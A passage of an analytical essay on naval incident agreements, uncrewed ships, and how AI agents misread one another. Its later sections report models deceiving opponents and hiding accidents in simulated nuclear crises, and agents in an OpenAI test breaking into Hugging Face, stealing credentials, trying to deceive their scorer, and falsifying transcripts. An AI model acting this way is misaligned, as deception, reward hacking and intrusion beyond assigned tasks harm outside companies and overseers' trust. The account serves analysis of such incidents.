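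Zlomek's legal argument is persuasive, and it makes the lack of progress look more like a choice. He asks whether China believes that unpredictable behaviour serves it better. Applying the memorandum would still leave out the Philippines and Vietnam, whose boats meet the China Coast Guard in the waters where the rammings take place. The memorandum binds neither country, and China owes them nothing under it.

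A regional agreement could include those countries. In September 2016 China and the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed to apply CUES in the South China Sea. Their statement kept the code's restriction to navies. ASEAN and China have spent years negotiating a code of conduct for the same waters, and Ong-Webb and colleagues warned in 2017 that it might leave out coast guards and militia too. They proposed widening CUES either in phases or all at once, depending on relations between governments in the region. In 2023 Kulkarni and colleagues still described the code-of-conduct talks as protracted.

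Experts from across the region showed little enthusiasm for a wider, binding CUES at two workshops held for Kulkarni and colleagues' project. They ranked 13 proposals by how urgent, desirable and feasible each seemed. The proposal to extend CUES to coast guards, commercial ships and private boats and make it legally binding came tenth, or twelfth once ties are counted. Because it combined two demands, the ranking cannot show whether participants objected to including more vessels or doubted that governments would accept a binding text. A voluntary version for coast guards alone might have ranked higher.

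### Whether signals help when the risk is deliberate

After the Decatur encounter, Storey asked what use CUES was if some parties ignored it in the tense situations it was written for. The question was reasonable, because the Lanzhou's crew already had the words to tell the Decatur to leave, and the two navies had practised the code together. Bill Hayton, a researcher at the London institute Chatham House, told Power and Wong that the Chinese may have deliberately increased the antagonism.

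On this view, China deliberately creates danger to assert its claim to these waters, so clearer signals cannot remove it. The Maritime Executive has observed that Chinese reactions to Taiwan Strait voyages vary with diplomatic developments, which supports this view because danger caused by carelessness or poor training would not vary that way. Li's answer in Singapore also supports it, since he treated the presence of foreign ships as the problem and their departure as the solution. Malcolm Davis, an Australian analyst, concluded from the speech that China wanted the US Navy out of East Asian waters altogether. That may go too far, since Li, as defence minister, could have been asking for more than his government expected to get.

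Defenders of the code expect less from it. David Shear, a senior American defence official, told the Senate in September 2015 that its use had lowered "the likelihood of miscalculations that could lead to dangerous escalation". Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said CUES and similar guidelines were designed only to prevent accidents caused by reckless or overly assertive captains in open waters. Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, argued in 2023 that militaries whose governments disagree about navigation rights still need to meet safely. A captain on either side can misjudge a turn or mishear a message even without orders to intimidate anyone.

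Much of the disagreement is about how many dangerous encounters are accidental. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 in a year, of which 15 are deliberate and five accidental. A code that prevents four of the five accidents leaves 16 dangerous encounters. Newspapers would report nearly as many as before, and critics would say the code had failed, although it could have prevented only one more. If 15 were accidental and five deliberate, a code that prevented the same share of accidents would prevent 12 of the 20.

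Deliberate passes can also end in an accident. The Lanzhou's captain probably did not want to wreck his ship, but at 45 yards a jammed rudder or an unexpected turn could have caused a collision. A radio warning can make such a pass safer but may also make it more tempting, as in the Black Sea in 1988. The evidence from the Western Pacific cannot show which effect is larger, but it suggests that navies should judge CUES mainly by how often crews misunderstand each other.

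Measuring that would require records of uneventful meetings as well as near misses. The top-ranked proposal at the workshops was for regional centres with compulsory incident reporting. Their database would help governments agree on what counts as a dangerous incident. Participants thought that China would be worse off staying out while others reported its conduct. But if only China's rivals contributed to the database, Beijing could dismiss it as selective, and governments would still have no shared account of later encounters.

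## Applying the rules to uncrewed ships and aircraft

On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter struck an American MQ-9 Reaper, a surveillance drone that can also carry missiles, in international airspace over the Black Sea. The drone crashed. Shugart (2024) writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the Russian pilot had dumped fuel and flown in front of the drone, and that this would have violated INCSEA if the MQ-9 had been crewed. Moscow denied any contact and said the drone had lost control after a sharp manoeuvre.

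Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, is right about what INCSEA covers. Article I defines an aircraft as a "manned" military craft, so the Reaper falls outside Article IV, which governs how pilots approach the other side's aircraft and ships. It is less clear whether the same acts would have breached Article IV if the Reaper had carried a crew. The article does not mention fuel, and its ban on dropping objects protects ships rather than aircraft. That leaves only the duty of caution, as with the barrel roll around an American aircraft in 2016. A pilot who hits the aircraft he is approaching would find it hard to argue that he had met that duty.

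The gap applies to both sides. An American operator who sent an armed drone towards a Russian frigate as if to attack it would not breach Article IV, because the drone is not an "aircraft" under the agreement.

Wider coverage would probably not have saved the Reaper. In *Autonomy and International Stability*, a 2024 report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Shugart doubts that confidence-building measures would have prevented the collision, since nothing stops a government that wants to break them. He adds that broken agreements can still limit the damage. Indian and Chinese troops clashed in 2020 despite several border agreements, but they fought with fists and clubs, perhaps because those agreements restricted weapons along the border.

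### What the rules assume about a crew

INCSEA and Article 29 of the law of the sea convention both require a warship to have a crew under naval discipline. The US–Chinese memorandum of 2014 borrows its definition of a military vessel from Article 29 and CUES. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* says this definition seems to leave out uncrewed craft. CUES mentions uncrewed aircraft but does not count uncrewed vessels as warships. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* explains that lawyers disagree about whether an uncrewed platform is a vessel at all.

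Whether an uncrewed craft counts as a military vessel matters when another country picks it up. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater glider from the sea off the Philippines while the crew of the survey ship that had come to collect it protested by radio. The United States called the glider a sovereign vessel, while China called it an unidentified device that might endanger shipping and returned it five days later. In the 2014 memorandum, each side agreed not to board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent, but the Chinese crew did not break that commitment if a glider is not a military vessel.

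Other rules protect people but not machines. The memorandum discourages crews from shining lights at a bridge or lasers at personnel, but Shugart points out that it has no guidance on blinding an uncrewed vessel's sensors or jamming the link to its operator. Either act could make the vessel turn into the path of another ship. The gap is smaller between Washington and Moscow, because their 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities covers both lasers that could damage equipment and harmful interference with command networks. Those terms fit a drone's camera and data link reasonably well, though the negotiators were probably not thinking of drones.

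Drones also weaken the ban on aiming weapons. A destroyer's crew usually has to aim a weapon before attacking, but an explosive boat attacks by running into its target, as Ukrainian boats have done to Russian ships in the Black Sea. A surveillance boat approaching for a closer look may follow the same course. *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found that almost half of the uncrewed maritime systems it reviewed can carry weapons, and that incidents involving such systems have risen notably since 2023. A captain therefore has some reason to fear an unknown boat, and cannot watch a gun mount to check that it isn't about to attack.

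The captain also can't learn much by calling the drone. Uncrewed craft may lack equipment for the usual radio frequencies, and CUES provides no way to communicate with them. In the earlier illustration, an unanswered call raised the chance of attack from 47% to 78%. If no drone can answer, whether harmless or hostile, an unanswered call leaves the estimate at 47%. A harmless drone then looks no more suspicious for failing to answer, but the captain has lost an easy way to tell it from a hostile one.

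Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* notes that existing rules require precautions such as a constant lookout, which a vessel without a crew cannot take in the ordinary sense. But human error is the most common cause of collisions at sea, and CNAS suggests that autonomous navigation may reduce it. As long as it is working properly, a machine that follows the COLREGs on every watch would be easier to predict than a tired officer.

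### Orders, programs and faults

When a crewed destroyer turns towards another ship, the other captain mainly has to decide whether the turn was deliberate. A drone can make the same turn because its remote operator ordered it, its software initiated it, its rudder jammed, or someone interfered with its controls.

The second case is the awkward one, because the turn may be neither ordered nor a fault. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by the defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, describes autonomous systems that work exactly as programmed and still do what no commander would have wanted. Their example of an order that people can follow is "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". They thought even the most advanced AI then could not understand such guidance. Newer AI systems can, but a foreign captain cannot see what software a drone runs, or how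 it would weigh the two halves of the order when they conflict.

Uncrewed craft also make complaints harder to settle. A Soviet admiral could question his pilot and promise to punish him. An admiral whose drone has cut across a carrier's bow may have to ask a contractor for the logs, and sharing the explanation with the other navy might reveal how the drone makes decisions. He could still promise to change the software. If he kept that promise, it would be a better remedy than a reprimand because it would correct every drone of that type.

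### The proposed autonomous incidents agreement

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on INCSEA, with rules for how autonomous systems should behave near other countries' forces, especially at sea and in the air. Governments would share information about planned deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries would consult when questions arose, possibly over a hotline. The agreement would have to be written down so that everyone knew what to expect, though it need not be legally binding.

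They also looked back to maritime prize law, which from the twelfth century regulated which ships a captain could attack in wartime, how ships identified themselves, and what happened to captured cargo and crews. Captains out of reach of their governments needed rules set in advance, as do drones that have lost contact with their operators.

Submarines in the First World War could obey prize law only by surfacing, where their targets might sink them, so their commanders stopped obeying it. A rule that makes drones show lights or broadcast their positions could fail in the same way, since many drones are useful partly because they are hard to find. Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, expects uncrewed vessels to become smaller, stealthier and more useful for "gray-zone" activity, meaning coercion short of open conflict.

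Horowitz and Scharre prefer rules that governments have a selfish reason to keep. One is a "shoot-second posture", under which autonomous craft return fire but never fire first. A government could announce it without waiting for others, and if every government adopted it, nobody would gain by starting a fight with a drone.

A policy of shooting second is stable in principle, but it depends on the drone detecting attacks correctly. A warning shot, a flare or a false sensor reading could cause it to fire, and the other side's drones would then have a real attack to respond to. Suppose a drone wrongly detects an attack once in 10,000 encounters. A fleet with 10,000 encounters a year would fire on an innocent party about once a year, even though its government's policy really was to shoot second.

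### What another navy can check

Anyone nearby can observe a drone's behavior but not its software, so Horowitz and Scharre thought that rules for conduct had a better chance of succeeding than limits on software. The 2024 CNAS report extends this reasoning by sorting the possible subjects of an agreement by whether the other side could verify them.

| Another navy can often check | Another navy cannot readily check |
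|---|---|
| Weapons visible on the outside | Whether a person or software is in control |
| Position, speed, altitude and visible numbers | Programmed or trained rules for using force in an emergency |
| Conduct in routine encounters | How the owner would react to losing the craft |
| Lights and markings | Which state owns it, or whether a company operates it for one |
| Broadcast identity and position, compared with radar | How many craft are in an area altogether |
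| Spoken warnings | Whether it carries a nuclear weapon |

In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre suggested using lights, flags or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous a craft was. A passing crew can see that a light is on but can't check whether it is accurate. Horowitz and Scharre recognised this problem and wrote that such signals would need strong incentives for honesty. They also pointed out that operators have misunderstood the automation in their own systems, sometimes with fatal results, so a stranger reading a coloured light would probably do worse. A light that means "nobody aboard" would be more useful because it is simpler and easier to confirm.

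A drone's autonomy can also change during an encounter. A remotely piloted craft may switch to its own software when jamming cuts its control link. This is one reason the report treats all uncrewed craft as a single category.

A drone's programmed rules of engagement are hard to check in advance, but another navy could discover some of them by provocation. Shugart's report mentions that an adversary might harass a drone to see how it responds. Captains vary, and the same captain may tolerate a close pass one day but not the next. If a drone's software always turns it away at 300 metres, a few approaches will reveal this, and every other craft running that software will do the same. Navies keep their standing rules secret to prevent this kind of discovery, so they may want their drones to be a little unpredictable, whereas an incidents agreement would require predictable behaviour.

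### Three steps and a signal for lost control

CNAS recommends that the United States start alone, or with friendly navies that already use CUES. Its suggested partners include Australia, Japan, Indonesia and the Philippines. They would declare that their uncrewed craft will follow the existing rules for encounters, but would keep the right to suspend the declaration at any time. The United States would then use its regular maritime talks with China to negotiate small amendments that bring uncrewed craft under the existing texts.

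A fuller agreement would come last. It would set radio frequencies on which crewed ships could reach uncrewed ones, protect sensors and control links from interference, and bar nuclear weapons from uncrewed craft. The nuclear ban fits poorly with the report's own advice, since the report describes the presence of such a weapon as impossible to verify. The two governments could also name areas where their uncrewed craft would be unarmed. Shugart doubts that either would accept permanent areas, but thinks they could announce temporary ones when tensions rose.

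The most original proposal is a way to tell the other side that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under its owner's control. Disabled ships already use black balls and red lights to signal something similar. A drone might show a warning when it loses contact, but a faulty drone may be unable to, so its headquarters would also need a way to contact the other navy.

A government could order a collision and then falsely blame the machine. But a government that disowns a drone has little ground for complaint if the other navy destroys it or tows it away for study, and it has admitted to a rival that its equipment is unreliable. These consequences should discourage false claims about expensive craft, though they will do less to discourage them about a cheap boat that its owner expected to lose anyway.

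Shugart's final step also lets either side exempt its uncrewed craft from everything except the nuclear ban, for as long as it likes. The clause would make an agreement easier to reach, and nobody could treat a lawful suspension as cheating. But if a navy suspends the rules just before a confrontation, its rival learns that the navy's drones may now behave differently without learning how, and a nervous rival could take the notice as preparation for an attack.

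### Testing the ideas in exercises

CNAS tested its proposals in a tabletop exercise, a discussion in which experts play through an imagined crisis. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, ran it at a workshop in Washington. Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund the project, sent an observer. In the scenario, China was holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands in 2030, and the United States sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Both countries deployed large numbers of autonomous craft. The participants included current and former American officials, military officers, diplomatic specialists and AI researchers. The organisers divided them into groups and asked each how the crisis might unfold with a different set of confidence-building measures in place.

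According to Breaking Defense, the participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China refused them, or agreed and then cheated. Shugart told the outlet that Washington would give up little, because American drones would probably follow similar rules anyway, and that a public declaration would put pressure on Beijing. At the least, he said, American craft would not add to the confusion. He has also conceded that moving first might make China more suspicious.

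Shugart reports, however, that the measures may be ineffective once a crisis has begun, since both governments could set them aside to use their drones. The two findings are compatible, because rules that governments abandon in a crisis can still prevent the accident that would have caused it. But a single workshop is weak evidence for either. Giving the groups different measures was sensible, but the groups were so small that differences between them may have come from who was in each group. The exercise also cannot show how Beijing would respond, because Americans were imagining the Chinese decisions.

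In an earlier wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes the game. The players commanded crewed and uncrewed forces in a confrontation and could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. They used those settings to signal resolve, much as a commander might put a crew on alert.

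Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter an attack better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly those meant to reduce tension. Their exploratory study was built around one game, so it shows that speed can cause inadvertent escalation but not how often it does. Autonomy is also hard to use as a signal because it is on CNAS's list of things that another navy cannot check. A commander who hands control to software to look determined has to tell the other side and be believed.

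### Whether losing a drone calms a crisis

Some strategists think drones make crises safer because a government can lose one without having any deaths to avenge. Shugart describes them as a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. A government that wants to show anger can destroy a drone, and the owner can protest without retaliating.

Events in 2015 fit this view. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. The next month Turkey shot down a Russian bomber, one of the crew died, and Moscow imposed sanctions. The comparison is imperfect, because a bomber is worth more than a small drone and Russia could pretend the drone was not its own. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Donald Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing about 150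 people would not have been proportionate. The absence of American deaths seems to have mattered, but the United States still came close to striking Iran.

Critics reply that if destroying a drone carries little risk, governments will do it more often. Russian pilots harassed American MQ-9s over Syria as well as the Black Sea, and might have been more careful around crewed aircraft. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems’ Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* raises the related question of whether the side using drones may start more fights, or strike harder, when its own people are out of danger. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* examined this question with a mathematical model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. It found that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, lowering the economic cost or raising the political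 rewards of fighting, though none of these effects is guaranteed.

The argument that destroying a drone is less likely to escalate a crisis is more convincing for a single loss than for a year of encounters. Each destroyed drone may carry less danger than a destroyed aircraft with a crew, but a government that destroys one without consequences may try again, and its rival may begin to arm its drones or escort them with crewed fighters. The argument also assumes that only machines are at risk. The Russian fighter that hit the Reaper had a pilot, whose death Moscow would have had to explain if the fighter had crashed too. CNAS expects meetings between crewed and uncrewed craft to be at least as common as meetings between two drones.

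A navy that promises to treat drones like crewed ships gives up the option of attacking a drone as a limited way to show anger. Governments that value this option may prefer to leave the definitions as they are, despite the case for better rules.

### Civilian codes and naval practice

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous merchant ships. In early 2024 it planned to have voluntary guidance in effect in 2025 and binding rules in 2028. Later that year its safety committee delayed both, planning to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and have a mandatory one take effect in January 2032.

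Neither version would bind navies, because the code is for cargo ships under the main convention on safety at sea, which exempts warships. A navy could still copy parts of it, and shipbuilders may fit the same sensors and radios to both kinds of vessel. Changes to the COLREGs would matter more, because those regulations apply to warships, and both INCSEA and CUES depend on them. Shugart lists issues that would need attention, including lights and sound signals for uncrewed vessels, the role of the master, and the responsibility of a remote operator.

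Naval practice has developed case by case. In August and September 2022, Iranian forces seized American sail drones in the Persian Gulf and then the Red Sea, called them a danger to shipping, and released them after American warships arrived. China gave a similar reason for taking an American underwater glider in 2016. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that some navies feel free to seize uncrewed craft when they would never board a crewed one, and that they will return the craft if the owner objects strongly enough.

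The agreement that Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021 was still only a proposal five years later. Horowitz (2026) made the case for it again in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, this time as a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning. He suggested building it on the existing US–Chinese talks about maritime incidents. Those talks could begin with the definition of a military vessel in the 2014 memorandum. Extending that definition to uncrewed craft would not require either side to reveal any software, but China would have to accept that it could not seize another glider.

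## How AI agents read and misread each other

A manufacturer's AI agent (an AI system that acts towards a goal with little step-by-step direction) sells spare parts online, and another company's agent asks it for the same price 400 times in a minute. The requests may be a harmless check for a discount, a fault that has left the buyer's agent stuck in a loop, or a hostile attempt by its owner to overload the seller's system. The seller's agent sees the same requests in each case, much as a captain sees the same turn from a drone whether its operator ordered it or its rudder jammed.

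Each agent also follows standing rules that the other cannot see. Some are instructions from its owner, such as a maximum price. Others are habits the underlying model acquired in training, when its developer adjusted it using examples and feedback. A navy can look up its own rules of engagement, and a company can reread the instructions it gave its agent, but neither the company nor the developer can list everything that training added. The agent may therefore act in ways that its owner, as well as the other agent, does not expect.

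The comparison with warships is loose in some respects. A warship's flag and hull usually show which navy it belongs to, while a request on a network may carry no reliable sign of its owner. Agents can also be warier than captains, because a selling agent that wrongly refuses a customer loses only one sale. By the earlier reasoning about when to fire, it should break off on quite weak evidence. But an agent may deal with thousands of strangers a day, and if it breaks off too readily, it will turn away many honest customers.

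*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts multi-agent failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. In conflict, their goals clash, and in collusion, they cooperate against other people's interests. Accidental collisions at sea correspond to miscoordination, and deliberate shouldering corresponds to conflict. INCSEA does not address collusion, since its negotiators had no reason to fear that American and Soviet ships would cooperate against their own navies.

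### Announced moves and actual moves

In a simulated crisis, a researcher can compare what a model announced with what it did and how its opponent interpreted both. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself.

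Every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then publicly announced what it would do and separately chose what it actually did. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's announcement until the following turn.

Naval signals give a captain notice of a manoeuvre in time to turn away if the other ship does something else. The announcements in Payne's game were less useful because they arrived after the move, when they could only show whether the sender had told the truth.

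| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move matched the announcement | 75.3% | 71.7% | 50.0% |
| Move was more aggressive than announced | 9.9% | 17.8% | 24.2% |
| Move was less aggressive than announced | 14.8% | 10.5% | 25.8% |
| Forecast of the opponent's move was about right | 59% | 66% | 51% |

A loose definition of a match inflates these rates. Payne gave each option a number, hidden from the models, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, and counted a match when the move was within 50 points of the announcement. But all 11 conventional options lie between 3 and 100, so announcing large military exercises (40) and then launching a full-scale assault (80) counts as a match. A player who picked both its announcement and its move at random from the conventional options would match about two-thirds of the time.

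At the nuclear levels, neighbouring options are at least 50 points apart, so the test is much stricter. This favours GPT-5.2, whose moves averaged 78 points in games without a deadline, compared with 187 for Claude and 183 for Gemini, so its small lead over Claude means little. The gap between Claude and Gemini is better evidence because they played at similar levels.

In Payne's most worrying result, Claude's moves matched its announcements 84% of the time when the moves were below 200 points, but between 200 and 500 points only 27% matched and 70% were more aggressive than announced. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later, and notes that opponents did not adapt even though they could see Claude's record.

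Some of the contrast comes from the method. The test is stricter at higher levels, and because Payne sorted turns by how aggressive the move was, the higher groups contain more moves that went beyond the announcement. He also quotes a private note as Claude's acknowledgement of the strategy, but in the quoted part Claude explains why it went further than it expected its opponent to go and does not mention misleading anyone. Claude did sometimes announce one thing and do something far worse, though it is less clear that it planned this from the start. In one case, it announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward and then threatened to destroy cities.

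### Accidents that looked deliberate

Payne also built accidents into the games. When a model chose a nuclear-level move, there was a 5–15% chance that the software would replace the move with a more aggressive one. Only that model was informed of the change. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

The software prompted models to consider telling the other side about an accident, and none did. Claude wrote in one private assessment that its accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate escalation, because the opponent might take both for parts of a plan. Opponents interpreted accidents as deliberate aggression. Even if a player had disclosed an accident, it could not have proved it, and an aggressor could have made the same claim.

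Payne calls the opponents' reading a fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. This criticism is only partly fair. By his approximate turn counts, the models' moves exceeded their announcements by 50 points or more about 105 times. Even if all 46 accidents are among these, more than half of the excesses were deliberate, so an opponent who always assumed intent would have been right more often than not. The opponents' mistake was to rule out an accident when one could have been nearly as likely as a deliberate move.

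The accidents may also have distorted the match rates. In one example, Payne lists GPT-5.2 as announcing a move worth 725 points and making one worth 1,000, although the model had chosen 725 and an accident raised it to 1,000. If he used the same convention throughout, the table counts some malfunctions as broken promises. Payne could correct for this because he had the complete records of both sides, but a player who saw only the moves could not.

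GPT-5.2 may have made the opposite mistake about Claude. It attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to "poor self-calibration". If Payne is right about Claude's strategy, GPT-5.2 mistook hostility for incompetence. It also tended to predict milder moves than its opponents made, while Gemini tended to predict harsher ones, so two models could interpret the same conduct quite differently.

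### When a good record misleads

GPT-5.2's opponents learned to expect restraint from it, and that expectation later hurt them. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its average move rose from 78 points to 200.

In one game against Gemini with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 was restrained for most of the game. On turn 18 it made a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault. On turn 19 Gemini cited this pattern of not acting on its words and predicted another conventional move. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war.

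Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint, though he acknowledges that the deadline alone may have changed its behaviour. The deadline is the simpler explanation, especially since GPT-5.2 had announced the campaign it chose on turn 19. In either case, Gemini could infer little about turn 19 from the 18 turns it had studied. Standing rules are also hard to infer from past conduct, because some of them cover situations that have not yet arisen.

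An earlier experiment suggests that some models are easier to exploit than others. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) collected nearly 32,000 decisions from models playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that betrayed it, and Claude was more flexible. An agent that assumes its counterpart is as cooperative as it is can therefore misjudge it badly.

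Trust did not guarantee safety either. In the crisis games, the two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, yet one of them used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also believed each other, and they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These are single games, but the difference makes sense, because believing an opponent's threats is reassuring only if the opponent is unlikely to carry them out. Two companies whose agents run on the same model should not assume the agents will avoid conflict with each other.

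### What the games can and cannot show

As Payne recounts, earlier studies also found language models quick to escalate. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found this tendency in several models in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found models significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Most of this work used single decisions or simplified payoffs, so it could not show how reputations formed over many turns.

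Payne's longer games have their own bias towards escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and enough territory won the game. The instructions in some scenarios added to this bias, in one case by stating that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession, which is unsurprising because a player who did would have lost territory to any opponent who did not.

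The most widely reported number needs the same caution. According to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. The paper itself gives 95% as the share of games for two very different acts, nuclear signalling by both sides and the use of tactical nuclear weapons by at least one side. Neither figure estimates what a model would do outside a contest that rewards escalation.

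There were also few games, though the change in GPT-5.2's results is probably real. If deadlines had made no difference, its four games without one would all have been among its six losses only about 3% of the time. But the deadlines came with particular stories about resources or survival, which may have affected the results as much as the deadlines themselves. Payne also expected newer versions, possibly with different behavior, to replace these models soon.

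"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told a reporter, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that models already advise human strategists. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI's main effect will be on how people think about escalation. A model that habitually mistakes accidents for aggression could do harm as an adviser, because an officer who asks it about a strange manoeuvre may never hear the innocent explanation.

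For agents that buy, sell or share a network, the games show what can go wrong but not how often. The models could mislead and misread opponents without being told to, although deception was easy because players gave their announcements and moves separately. Unlike Payne's players, deployed agents can usually end the conversation, check a claim or ask a person. But they too face hidden rules, and many will face deadlines, such as the close of an auction. A better test for commerce would have agents from different developers bargain repeatedly under realistic contracts, with occasional faults, and measure how often each agent mistook a fault for bad faith.

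### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to one company broke into the systems of another, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company did not know which model powered the system, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

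Both suggestions were wrong. The agents belonged to OpenAI. It was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off some of their safeguards for the tests. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never released. OpenAI described in an August report how it found out.

| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of its systems | Does not know that its agents are responsible |
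| 16 | Publishes its account of the intrusion | |
| 17 | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | | Receives an alert about its own systems and sees no connection |
| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the login credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and makes the connection |
| 21 | | Announces that its models were involved |

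OpenAI thus took four days from the public disclosure, and a week from the end of the intrusion, to recognise its own agents. On 17 July it approached Hugging Face as a possible victim. The alert two days later concerned activity that had played no part in the intrusion, and without it OpenAI might have taken longer. OpenAI had an earlier chance on 27 June, when its staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that the company missed several such signs.

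A naval commander normally knows where his ships are and what he has ordered them to do. OpenAI did not know that its agents had left the test, so if Hugging Face had asked on 13 July whether it was attacking, OpenAI would probably have said no and believed it. A victim that accepted this answer would have kept looking for another attacker. If the victim had been a military network during a crisis, its government might have blamed a rival state and retaliated within those four days.

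The two companies settled the matter by comparing evidence. The credentials OpenAI had found matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face's own investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Japan had proposed a similar exchange of data over the radar dispute, but South Korea refused. The exchange was easier for the companies because a stolen password reveals far less about its owner's capabilities than a raw radar recording does.

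A smaller misreading also affected Hugging Face. The company first tried to analyse its records of the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to a model it could run on its own machines. The false alarm was more serious than a lost sale because Hugging Face was the victim of a break-in and needed help quickly.

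### What the agents were after

The intruding agents took credentials and internal data over a weekend, so to outsiders they looked like thieves or spies. By the end of July, the accepted explanation was that they had been cheating. Fortune (2026) reported that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass OpenAI's test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

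The explanation changed again after two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer, the program that marked their test, rather than to steal answer keys.

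The agents already had a way to work out the answers. Mistakes in the test had made many of their tasks impossible to complete as intended, and they believed that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer as well as whether it was right. One agent passed this belief on to a newcomer, which then organised much of the work of deceiving the scorer. METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check. About 700 agents therefore joined an attack on an outside company largely to get round a check that did not exist.

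None of the labels from the spare-parts example quite fits. OpenAI calls its models' actions unintended, which makes them a fault from the owner's side. But these agents were not stuck in a loop, and METR reports that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Hugging Face suffered a hostile act even though no person had ordered one and the agents seem to have had no grievance against the company. The case is closest to what the Cooperative AI Foundation's report calls collusion, although all the agents had the same owner.

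The agents' purpose affected what they were likely to do next, though not whether Hugging Face should shut them out. A thief may leave once he has the files, while an agent trying to understand a scorer has reason to keep looking for as long as its test runs. OpenAI could have removed that reason by stopping the test or correcting the impossible tasks. Hugging Face could do neither, and until 20 July it did not know whom to ask.

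METR's account of the motive is the best available, but the evidence has weaknesses. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where noted. A model's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acted, a problem Payne raises about his own games.

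Even so, the investigators could read what the agents had written to themselves before acting, which no captain could do with the crew of another ship. Hugging Face could use its log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what the intruders had done, but the best evidence of why they had done it was in OpenAI's files.

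## What a shared code for AI agents would need

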